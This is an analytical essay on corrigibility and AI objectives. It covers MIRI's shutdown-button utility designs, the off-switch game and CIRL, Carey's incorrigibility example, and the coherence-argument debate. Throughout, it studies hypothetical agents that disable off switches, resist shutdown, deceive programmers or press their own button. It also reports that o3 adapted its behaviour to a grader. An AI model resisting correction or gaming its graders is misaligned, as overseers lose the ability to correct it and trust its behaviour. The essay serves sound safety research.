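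Greater capability can make the problem worse. A chess program that could reason about the world beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to rustle papers while the opponent was thinking. Russell and Norvig concluded that "the more intelligent the system, the more negative the consequences", which is too strong as a general rule. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a website that ranks posts, pursuing the incomplete objective raised the total value at first and lowered it only later. A slightly flawed objective can serve people well until the system becomes good enough to exploit what the objective leaves out.

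Russell put the criticism more bluntly in the 2022 essay *If We Succeed*, writing that the standard model, for all its achievements, "is a mistake". He argued that it takes a definition of intelligence that makes sense for humans and applies it to machines, but that people act irrationally if they deploy machines with fixed objectives that may well differ from their own. Russell would keep the standard model only as a special case, for tasks where people can state everything relevant completely and correctly.

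*Human Compatible* proposes a replacement for the textbook model, which is summarized in a 2020 80,000 Hours interview with Russell, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. In a way, this returns to the 1995 definition, in which outside observers set the standard of success, but the new machine has to find out what that standard is, which the 1995 agent did not need to know.

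The rest of the textbook changed less than its introduction. Russell and Norvig admitted that almost all the technical material in the fourth edition still assumed a known objective, and pointed to a few early results that did not, including one about a machine's off switch.

### Paying a machine to shut down

Researchers at MIRI had already tried to solve the off-switch problem while keeping the fixed utility function. MIRI announced the work in October (*New paper*, 2014), and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues presented it at a workshop the following January (*Corrigibility*, 2015). They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. By "rational agents" they meant agents in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and they did not cite Russell and Norvig's textbook.

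They looked for a utility function that would make an agent do five things:

- shut down if its programmers press a shutdown button;
- make no attempt to stop them from pressing it;
- make no attempt to press it or to get them to press it;
- build other agents only if those agents also obey the button;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

They disliked the idea of penalizing bad behaviour. An agent that loses utility for deceiving its programmers still has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, when a sensible engineer would redesign the coil.

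Instead they considered rewarding the agent for shutting down. The chess robot expects 100 wins if it stays on, faces a 10% chance of being switched off, and can disable the switch by giving up one win. If its designers count shutting down when told to as c wins, leaving the switch alone is worth 90 + 0.1c wins and disabling it is still worth 99, so the robot leaves the switch alone if c is more than 90. But if c is more than 100, it prefers being off to playing, and may do something alarming to make people press the switch.

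A payment between 90 and 100 works only while the robot expects the same number of wins. If an upgrade lets it expect 200 wins, a payment of 95 makes leaving the switch alone worth 189.5 and disabling it worth 199. The payment therefore has to change with the robot's expectations. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way around such incentives. Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the guard or the detonator, unless its designers could make it indifferent to whether the detonator went off.

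Soares and colleagues adapted the technique. Let N be the agent's normal utility function and S one that rewards shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets N. If somebody does, it gets:

S + (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses)

The middle term compensates the agent for any utility it loses by shutting down, and the last term removes any utility it would gain. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. If someone presses it, the agent shuts down, because only S then depends on its later actions.

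However, this agent plans exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It will not do the little extra work needed to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, however dangerous runaway machines would be. S assigns a large loss to runaway machines, but the correction terms cancel it.

The agent can also have a reason to press the button itself. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected N *given no press* is now 10, so the agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't change the coin's odds, but it ensures that when the coin lands tails, the agent is compensated as though it had landed heads.

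*Corrigibility* did not solve the problem. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might solve the coin case, but that the neglect of other machines would be harder to fix, since it follows from the balancing itself. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that expected utility maximization is enough to produce these results. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon that framework, and some later work, such as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), explores preferences that violate its axioms. Russell and others at Berkeley instead kept expected utility and changed the objective.

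### A robot that works for someone else's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. A robot could watch a person every morning, infer that the person values coffee, and adopt the same reward function, but then the robot would want coffee too. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by describing a game with two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows the reward function. The robot has "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", and learns what that involves as the game goes on. (These researchers, who included Russell, did cite the textbook, for its vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt in order to clean it up again.)

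Because the two players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, for some θ between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. If the robot expects people to behave that way, it concludes only that θ is below a half, plans for the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

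The robot in this game does well only if it treats what people do, including reaching for an off switch, as evidence about its own objective.

### The hotel booking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by telling the human its plan and letting the human allow the action or switch the robot off.

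In the textbook's example, a robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a busy person called Harriet. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through the same problem with the numbers from *Human Compatible*. Robbie considers the booking's value to Harriet equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. This means there is a 60% chance that the value is positive, with an average of 30, and a 40% chance that it is negative, with an average of −20.

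book at once: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10

ask first: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

If Harriet would like the hotel, she gets it either way. If she would not, she switches Robbie off and gets 0 instead of an average of −20. Asking adds 0.4 × 20, or 8. This gain is the textbook's value of information, which also made it worthwhile for a driver to check for a traffic jam before choosing a road.

The gain comes entirely from the bookings that Harriet would veto, so it shrinks as they become less likely:

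| Possible value of the booking | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the last row, Robbie is still just as uncertain about how much Harriet would like the hotel, but is certain that she would not dislike it. Her answer could not change what happens, so Robbie would not ask if asking took any of her time.

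Russell and Norvig overstated the result in their first chapter, where they wrote that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective." The last row of the table is a counterexample to the "if", since uncertainty about only the size of a benefit doesn't give the machine that incentive. The "only if" also fails for machines in general, because a designer can reward a machine for shutting down without making it uncertain about anything. *The Off-Switch Game* proves a narrower result. If the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

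Robbie and the chess robot both maximize expected utility. The chess robot's utility counts wins, so being switched off would reduce the number of wins it can expect. But Robbie is trying to maximize value to Harriet, so when she reaches for the switch, it learns that the booking was a bad idea. If Harriet approved 60% of bookings at random, Robbie would learn nothing from her answer, deferring would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Robbie would book at once. If Robbie were uncertain about Harriet's preferences but could never learn more about them, it would act exactly like a robot that was sure the booking was worth 10.

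Whether an agent that maximizes expected utility resists shutdown depends on what it values and on what it can learn from the person who can switch it off.

### When people make mistakes

The theorem assumes that Harriet always makes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They therefore also considered people who sometimes choose wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the value of an action follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

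incentive to defer = σ² × R − |μ| × C

C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. R is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, so it roughly measures how sensible the human is. A robot that is very unsure (a large σ²) may defer even to a fairly erratic person, while one that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong.

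In the hotel example, suppose that Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever answer is right. Asking is then worth 18 − 26ε, and Robbie asks unless ε is above about 31%. But if the booking's value lies between −10 and 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Robbie books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. Neth, who worked out the second case, thinks misleading answers are common in real life, since people lie and deceive themselves about what they want. Robbie would still be willing to hear Harriet's answer if it could ignore it, but deferring means it has to do what she says.

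Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argued in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that some disobedience is desirable. A robot that follows every order can do no better than the person giving the orders. They proved that a robot that infers the person's preferences from the orders, and acts on its best estimate, will do at least as well on average. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this decline in obedience is desirable. It is desirable if the robot's picture of the person is accurate, which Milli and colleagues assumed for the proof but did not expect in practice. They recommended that robots err on the side of obedience for the time being.

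To infer what people want from what they do, a machine has to account for their mistakes. Russell points out that a machine which assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve the cooperative game that also allows for imperfect people, but somebody still has to supply a model of their imperfections. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether human behaviour even approximately maximizes expected utility, given that people have limited powers of thought, hold values they cannot compare, and construct some preferences as they go along.

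### When the robot's assumptions are wrong

The proposal was meant to spare designers from writing down the correct objective. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that they still face a comparable task, because they must correctly specify which objectives the robot considers and the probability it assigns to each.

In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one. Depending on the human's preferences, the risky option is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. But in one robot out of ten, a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. It takes that option regardless of what the human recommends, because it expects more than 1 in both cases. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 across all games. No outcome is worth more than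 2, so the human loses on average however well the other games go.

Letting the human order a shutdown does not help, because the faulty robot treats the order as evidence about the human's preferences and still expects to do better by continuing. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the order, the human can average 0.9 per game. But if the robot can find a route around the point where the human could give the order, it takes that route, and the losses return.

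Milli and colleagues had studied a similar problem in simulations. A robot whose model left out some of the features a person cared about obeyed too little, while one whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to. They therefore advised designers to include too many features rather than too few. They also suggested a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether the orders fit its model. If they often don't, the robot should keep obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the performance of robots that were missing features.

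Carey objected that the check relies on the robot's own model of the world. If a programming error leads the robot to treat two different actions as one, it may calculate that it has predicted every order perfectly and still carry out the wrong action each time. If the error keeps it from ever shutting down, the human cannot stop it. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if they had made serious mistakes elsewhere. The rest of the system would need some reason not to remove the module, which is close to the problem Soares and colleagues had left open.

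This objection is more serious than the one about human error. People need an off switch most when designers have made a mistake they don't know about, and that is when the theorem's assumptions are least likely to hold.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Even without a programming error, the incentive to defer may not last. If Robbie studies Harriet's past trips until it is sure that the booking is worth between 20 and 30, it gains nothing by asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

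Soares and colleagues had made a related point before either of the Berkeley papers appeared. They described an agent that is meant to maximize people's internal satisfaction but does not know what satisfies them. Its programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can just tell it they are dissatisfied. But the agent is uncertain only about how to satisfy people, not about the programmers' mistaken assumption that satisfaction is what counts as good. It will therefore try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

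A robot that really knows what Harriet wants may still harm her by not asking because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed, she may have crucial information about the world that the robot lacks. She might know, for instance, that the hotel has just flooded. If Robbie allows for this possibility, it has a reason to ask even when it knows her preferences.

*Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), also co-written by Russell, extended the game to people who cannot see everything the AI sees. In this version, an AI may sometimes avoid shutdown even when the human it assists is perfectly rational and both play as well as possible. Avoiding shutdown may well serve the human's interests, but someone without the AI's information would struggle to tell such an AI from one pursuing the wrong goal.

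Designers could keep the robot more uncertain about Harriet's preferences than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of added uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Whether training can install the objective

All these arguments assume that the robot is trying to maximize value to the human, but someone has to build such a robot. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell said that two popular kinds of reinforcement learning agent "don't even have a representation of the objective at all." The reward shapes them during training, but they cannot represent uncertainty about whether it was the right reward. Russell was criticizing current methods, but this is also a problem for the proposal, because such an agent has no list of possible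 objectives for designers to make it uncertain about.

Rewarding a system for asking permission would not be enough to solve this. A system that asks to learn what Harriet prefers and one that asks because its grader rewards questions could behave identically throughout training. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that the second kind of system could arise, since the late snapshot changed its behaviour to suit whatever grader it had read about.

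The cooperative game at least specifies what designers should aim for, and in small problems they can program it directly. They might also be able to do so in larger systems if AI develops as Russell predicted in the 2022 essay. He expected the field to swing back over the following decade from end-to-end deep learning towards systems made of separate parts with well-defined meanings. A probability distribution over human preferences could be one of those parts. In 2025, Neth granted for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules such as maximizing expected utility, but noted that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

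## 2017 to 2024: does avoiding exploitation imply having goals?

Omohundro claimed in 2007 that anyone can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Yudkowsky developed this claim in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which Bales dates to 2015, and *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), both written for Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. The reasoning in these articles became known as the coherence argument, and over the next seven years critics challenged nearly every step.

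### The argument in steps

An agent follows a dominated strategy if some other available strategy is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Paying to trade in a circle is an example, because the agent could have kept what it had and its money too. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximizes expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
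2. Strong, general optimization removes dominated strategies, at least where a better one is cheap to find.
3. So a highly optimized AI will look to people as if it maximizes expected utility.
4. Anything that maximizes expected utility pursues goals, and therefore has reasons to survive, gather resources and resist shutdown.
5. So a highly optimized AI will have those reasons.

Yudkowsky's two articles defend the first three steps. Other writers often went on to the last two.

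One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator called Robert, who cares only about how many lives he saves. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he spends $900,000 more and saves two fewer lives than if he had done the reverse. To avoid such mistakes, he has to spend as if a life had a fixed price in dollars, though he need not have any price in mind. If he takes every option that costs less than $500,000 a life, refuses every option above $600,000, and is offered nothing in between, any price between those two figures fits his choices.

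Another example concerns independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third one should not change which one is preferred. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Economists call this pattern the Allais paradox, and no utility function fits it. If $0 has a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1, and $1 million a utility of u, the first preference requires u to be more than 0.9. The second requires 0.5u to be less than 0.45, which means u must be less than 0.9.

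Yudkowsky uses a switch to turn this into a loss. A coin is tossed, and on heads the player gets nothing. On tails, the player gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. A now gives $1 million for certain, while B is still a gamble, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back.

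A player who knows that both offers are coming, and expects to accept the second, can avoid this loss by refusing the first. Yudkowsky described his examples in a footnote as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not as proofs. For the real argument, he pointed to a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, which he did not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration.

The argument for the second step covers even an AI that does not care about being rational. An agent that has spent $150 on taxis and is back where it started can notice the waste, as can its programmers, and reinforcement learning would favour a system that avoided it. But no real agent can be perfectly coherent. For example, an agent might give a low probability that a mathematical theorem is true, and then a higher one that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true, because the lemma suggests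 a proof. Yudkowsky therefore claimed only that people would not be able to predict any large inconsistency in an advanced agent, since the agent could find and remove any that were simple enough for them to foresee.

He also listed ways this might fail. An inconsistency might not harm the agent. Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms with vast computing power, and then prevent it from modifying itself. There might even be a better decision theory that nobody has discovered. He concluded that, without further safeguards, the coherence of advanced AI "should not be a load bearing premise" of a safe way to develop it.

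### Any behaviour maximizes something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah attacked the step from maximizing expected utility to pursuing goals. His example was a robot that does nothing but twitch. As Fernandez explains in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, this robot perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to whatever its twitches actually cause and 0 to anything else they might have caused. The same trick works for every system. If π(h) is the action that a system takes after a history h, its utility function can be:

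U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

Whatever a system does, some utility function gives it the maximum every time. A chess robot maximizes one such function if it disables its off switch and another if it leaves the switch alone. If any utility function is allowed, knowing that a robot maximizes expected utility doesn't help predict what it will do with the switch.

The trick can even make paying into a money pump look rational. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Perhaps it likes bananas best at first, then carrots, then apples. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to someone who pays to fly to Paris, spends a few days there as they wanted, and then pays to fly home, without being exploited by the airline.

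One defence of Yudkowsky is that he was describing agents that already have goals, and that expected utility is the right model for those. Shah did not dispute this. In the discussion under Grace's essay, he wrote that the argument works for an agent that cares about fairly simple things. He was criticising a version he used to hear often, which went from a machine being superintelligent, with no other assumptions, to its obeying the axioms, and from there to its killing everyone. Shah thought it plausible that some very capable systems would not care about anything, and said it was at best questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

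Fernandez tried to close the gap by defining a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximizer. The twitching robot doesn't qualify, because a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is much shorter than one that models the world, computes what each possible twitch would cause and selects the one that occurs. Fernandez also proposed an informal version, in which a system seems goal-directed to a person if they can best predict it by treating it as a maximizer. A chess program seems goal-directed to most people, because they would predict its moves better by asking what they would play in its position than by working through its code by hand.

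Shah answered that this proves too much. Many people with no technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, and they need not fear that the laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to the informal test, which depends on what the observer knows, but it is weaker against the test of the shortest program, which doesn't depend on the observer's knowledge. One commenter noticed a more practical difficulty. To find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximizer, researchers would have to work out how it behaves and compare that with what a maximizer would do. If they could do that, they could check directly whether it would deceive them.

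### A pressure towards goals

Grace accepted that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but argued that it makes some behaviour more likely. Her argument assumes that preferences exist inside a system and are more than a pattern in its behaviour. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy where they are. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple will probably settle their argument eventually and drive off.

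Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership provided. An observer could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence. But if the assistant really wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, then it has a reason to change, as do the people who make it and use it. Competition from more consistent assistants would add to the pressure to change.

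Grace also had to show that such changes lead towards goals rather than twitching. She expects a system to end up close to where it started, but with fewer conflicts. If a creature treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a figure like twelve, and is unlikely to develop a passion for one particular sequence of trades. It then wastes less and so has more effect on the world, much as a car gets further when its two drivers stop taking turns steering towards different places.

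Grace admits that it is unclear how strong this pressure is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices known as the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. A creature that always pays more for red balls on Tuesdays has consistent preferences, so it is under no internal pressure to change. But an owner who sees no difference between Tuesdays and other days may want to change it.

In their exchange, Grace distinguished between weakly having goals, meaning having some drive towards something at least some of the time, and strongly having them, meaning pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She thought that coherence gives a system with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones. Shah agreed that this made sense but didn't commit to a view on how large the effect would be. He thought the weak point was the earlier inference that an intelligent system would have even weak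 goals. Grace then summarized the debate in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, and Shah said it looked good to him.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, complained that nobody knew what it would mean for a real system to be a coherent maximizer. He compared utility to the "health points" of video game characters, who die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and they obviously have something to do with health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem showing how to use health points to decide which patients to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, as utilities help economists, but not with designing livers.

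Ngo's criticism matters especially for Grace's argument, which depends on internal preferences that can conflict with each other. In a footnote, however, she defines a preference as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This describes behaviour, which one can always reinterpret using Shah's trick. The gym example works because readers already know what an assistant is for.

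### The theorems and the missing axiom

Shah had mostly left the first step of the argument unchallenged. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denied it in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He looked up the results that writers on AI risk had cited and found none showing that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility must follow dominated strategies.

| Result | What it establishes | What the argument would still need |
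|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility | A link between breaking the axioms and losing |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, and a link to losing |
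| Wald's complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximizes expected utility | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Wald's theorem comes closest, and Thornley's objection to it concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose something can still violate this axiom, because there are two ways to have no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second kind a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

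The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such gaps in 1997. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A-minus) but does not rank the album (B) against either.

1. It has A. Someone offers B in exchange, and since it does not prefer A, it may accept.
2. It now has B. Someone offers A-minus in exchange, and since it does not prefer B, it may accept again.

If it accepts both times, it has the egg without the dollar when it could have kept both. But its preferences don't require it to accept either offer. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg and the dollar when it took the album, and it considers the egg alone worse than the two together, so it keeps the album.

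This policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy did make an agent act against its preferences. The agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because the agent considers Y worse than X, but the agent considers Z even worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Then everything the agent could get by turning down X was worse than X, and an agent with foresight would have taken X.

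In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offered money pumps in support of all four axioms, but Thornley points out that the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are already complete. Even without that assumption, a trader can take money from an agent whose strict preferences form a simple circle. In reply to Thornley, Shah proved a small theorem that if no round trip of trades can make money for a trader, the agent's strict preferences can't form a circle. The theorem assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for moving from any world to any other. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it shows only that preferences should not be circular, which is much less than showing that an agent should maximize expected utility.

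The rest of their disagreement was largely about how to describe the theorem. Shah thought that a description in ordinary English need not list every assumption, and that the important one to flag was that the AI has goals at all. Thornley thought that writers had made a real mistake by leaving out completeness. Thornley seems to be right on this point, because a reader who does not know that the theorem assumes completeness will believe that a capable AI must have complete preferences.

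### Whether gaps in preferences cost anything

Four years earlier, the alignment researcher John Wentworth had also written that an agent with incomplete preferences need not lose anything, but he later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such an agent misses gains it could get by completing its preferences. Their example is two friends who share a pizza and accept a different topping only if both prefer it, so the pair as a whole has incomplete preferences.

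| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so these offers never get them from mushroom to pepperoni. Suppose they have mushroom on 20 evenings and can swap it for anchovy, and have anchovy on another 40 and can swap it for pepperoni. They veto all 60 offers. If they agree in advance to accept every offer, David gains 2 on each of the 20 evenings and loses 1 on each of the 40, so he is no better off. If they instead agree to accept every anchovy offer and toss a coin on each pepperoni offer, they can expect to have mushroom on 20 fewer evenings, pepperoni on 20 more, and anchovy as often as before. David and John each expect to gain 20 in total.

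Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these has a reason to fill them, by contract or by modifying itself. They call their argument a sketch and list several weaknesses. The friends ignore the future whenever they respond to an offer, yet they sign a contract for the sake of the future. The argument also assumes the friends agree about which offers are likely, though friends who disagreed might bet with each other instead.

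In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) argues that incomplete preferences do not force an agent into dominated strategies. Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It rejects any plan worse than another available plan, picks freely among the rest, and avoids options that would make it regret an earlier choice. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, including in many cases where it is uncertain what will happen. The proofs cover an agent that keeps revising its plan and one that predicts its own later choices. An agent that sticks to its original plan needs no separate proof, since it never carries out a plan it would have rejected at the start.

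The two results are closer than they look. If the pizza friends compared whole plans, they would reject the plan of refusing every offer, because the coin-toss plan is better for both. An ordinary maximizer might also follow the coin-toss plan if its utilities were a weighted average of the friends' utilities, with two thirds of the weight on David's and one third on John's. It would value mushroom at 4/3 and both anchovy and pepperoni at 7/3, so it would accept every anchovy offer and would not mind tossing a coin over pepperoni. In a problem of this kind, with fixed probabilities and the option of randomizing, every undominated plan maximizes some such average, though the agent's preferences don't determine which one.

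Petersen calls the worry that incomplete preferences will gradually turn into complete ones "trammelling". Once Thornley's agent has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses the egg alone, and an observer could easily conclude that it prefers the album. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have chosen the water. Petersen also proves a limit on how far agents' behaviour can come to resemble complete preferences when they meet options they had never thought of. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the rule only moves all the trammelling to the start.

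Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the argument. A complete utility function may be enough to predict what an agent does once it has chosen a plan. Bales, who is interested in predicting AI, suspects for that reason that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds. But the original gap in the agent's preferences could be very useful for designing an AI. Thornley has proposed using it to build agents that do not resist shutdown, which would work only if the agent keeps the gap for as long as it operates.

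### Whether an AI would take the trouble

Even if every departure from expected utility left an agent open to loss, it would not follow that AI developers or AI systems would remove them all. Bales gives the example of a company board with three members who vote on X, Y and Z:

- Alice prefers Z to X and X to Y.
- Bob prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- Carol prefers Y to Z and Z to X.

The three members of a board can each have consistent preferences while the board as a whole prefers X to Y by two votes to one, Y to Z by two to one, and Z to X by two to one. Many boards still decide by majority vote even though companies face fierce competition, presumably because hardly anyone ever exploits such cycles or because voting has other advantages.

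The benefits of being consistent are smaller than they appear. A rival has to know about the inconsistency, want to use it, and have something suitable to trade. A rival who wants to take advantage of an AI can usually find an easier way, such as lying to it or knowing more about the stock market. Consistency also has costs. Effort that goes into removing a harmless circle could go into learning about stock markets instead. Calculating expected utilities exactly is beyond any computer if the agent describes the world in enough detail, and so is acting as if it had calculated them. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms, perhaps because simpler preferences are easier to keep in order. (Animals are of course a rather distant guide to AI.)

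Bales also finds that nobody has a money pump for continuity, the axiom that rules out an outcome so bad that no odds could justify risking it. An AI that regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be unwise, but each penny removes a risk, so the AI isn't guaranteed to lose. Such an AI could avoid every kind of exploitation and still not be an expected utility maximizer in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

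Bales thinks a more modest claim survives. Optimization will probably push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they meet often or where somebody is likely to exploit them. People are the most likely exploiters, so this is close to Yudkowsky's claim about how advanced AI would look to people. But to predict anything from it, one also has to know roughly what the utility function is like. If the function counts every chess game won, at any time and in any place, the machine has a use for more computers and more time, but that conclusion comes mostly from the assumption about its goal.

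*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, from 2024, argues against using expected utility theory as a standard for AI, which is a separate use from predicting what AI will be like. It draws on objections like the one about completeness to argue that a rational agent need not maximize expected utility, so designers have no general obligation to build AI that does. It adds that the theory doesn't restrict which preferences are acceptable, so an assistant that consistently deceived its users could satisfy every axiom. The paper therefore proposes judging an AI system by standards that suit its role, much as people judge a doctor or a teacher. The people the system affects would agree on those standards.

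### What still stands

If an agent with circular preferences also cares about money, time or anything else it uses up by cycling through its options, those preferences leave it worse off. Designers and the agent then have some reason to remove them, and training may remove them too. No objection has refuted this part of the argument, and it makes Grace's pressure towards consistency plausible for systems that already have conflicting aims.

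The claim that a capable AI must have complete preferences turned out not to be a theorem. In some decision problems, an agent that avoids dominated strategies will still act as if it were maximizing some utility function, and that may be enough for someone forecasting its behavior. The assumption that preferences are continuous has no comparable support.

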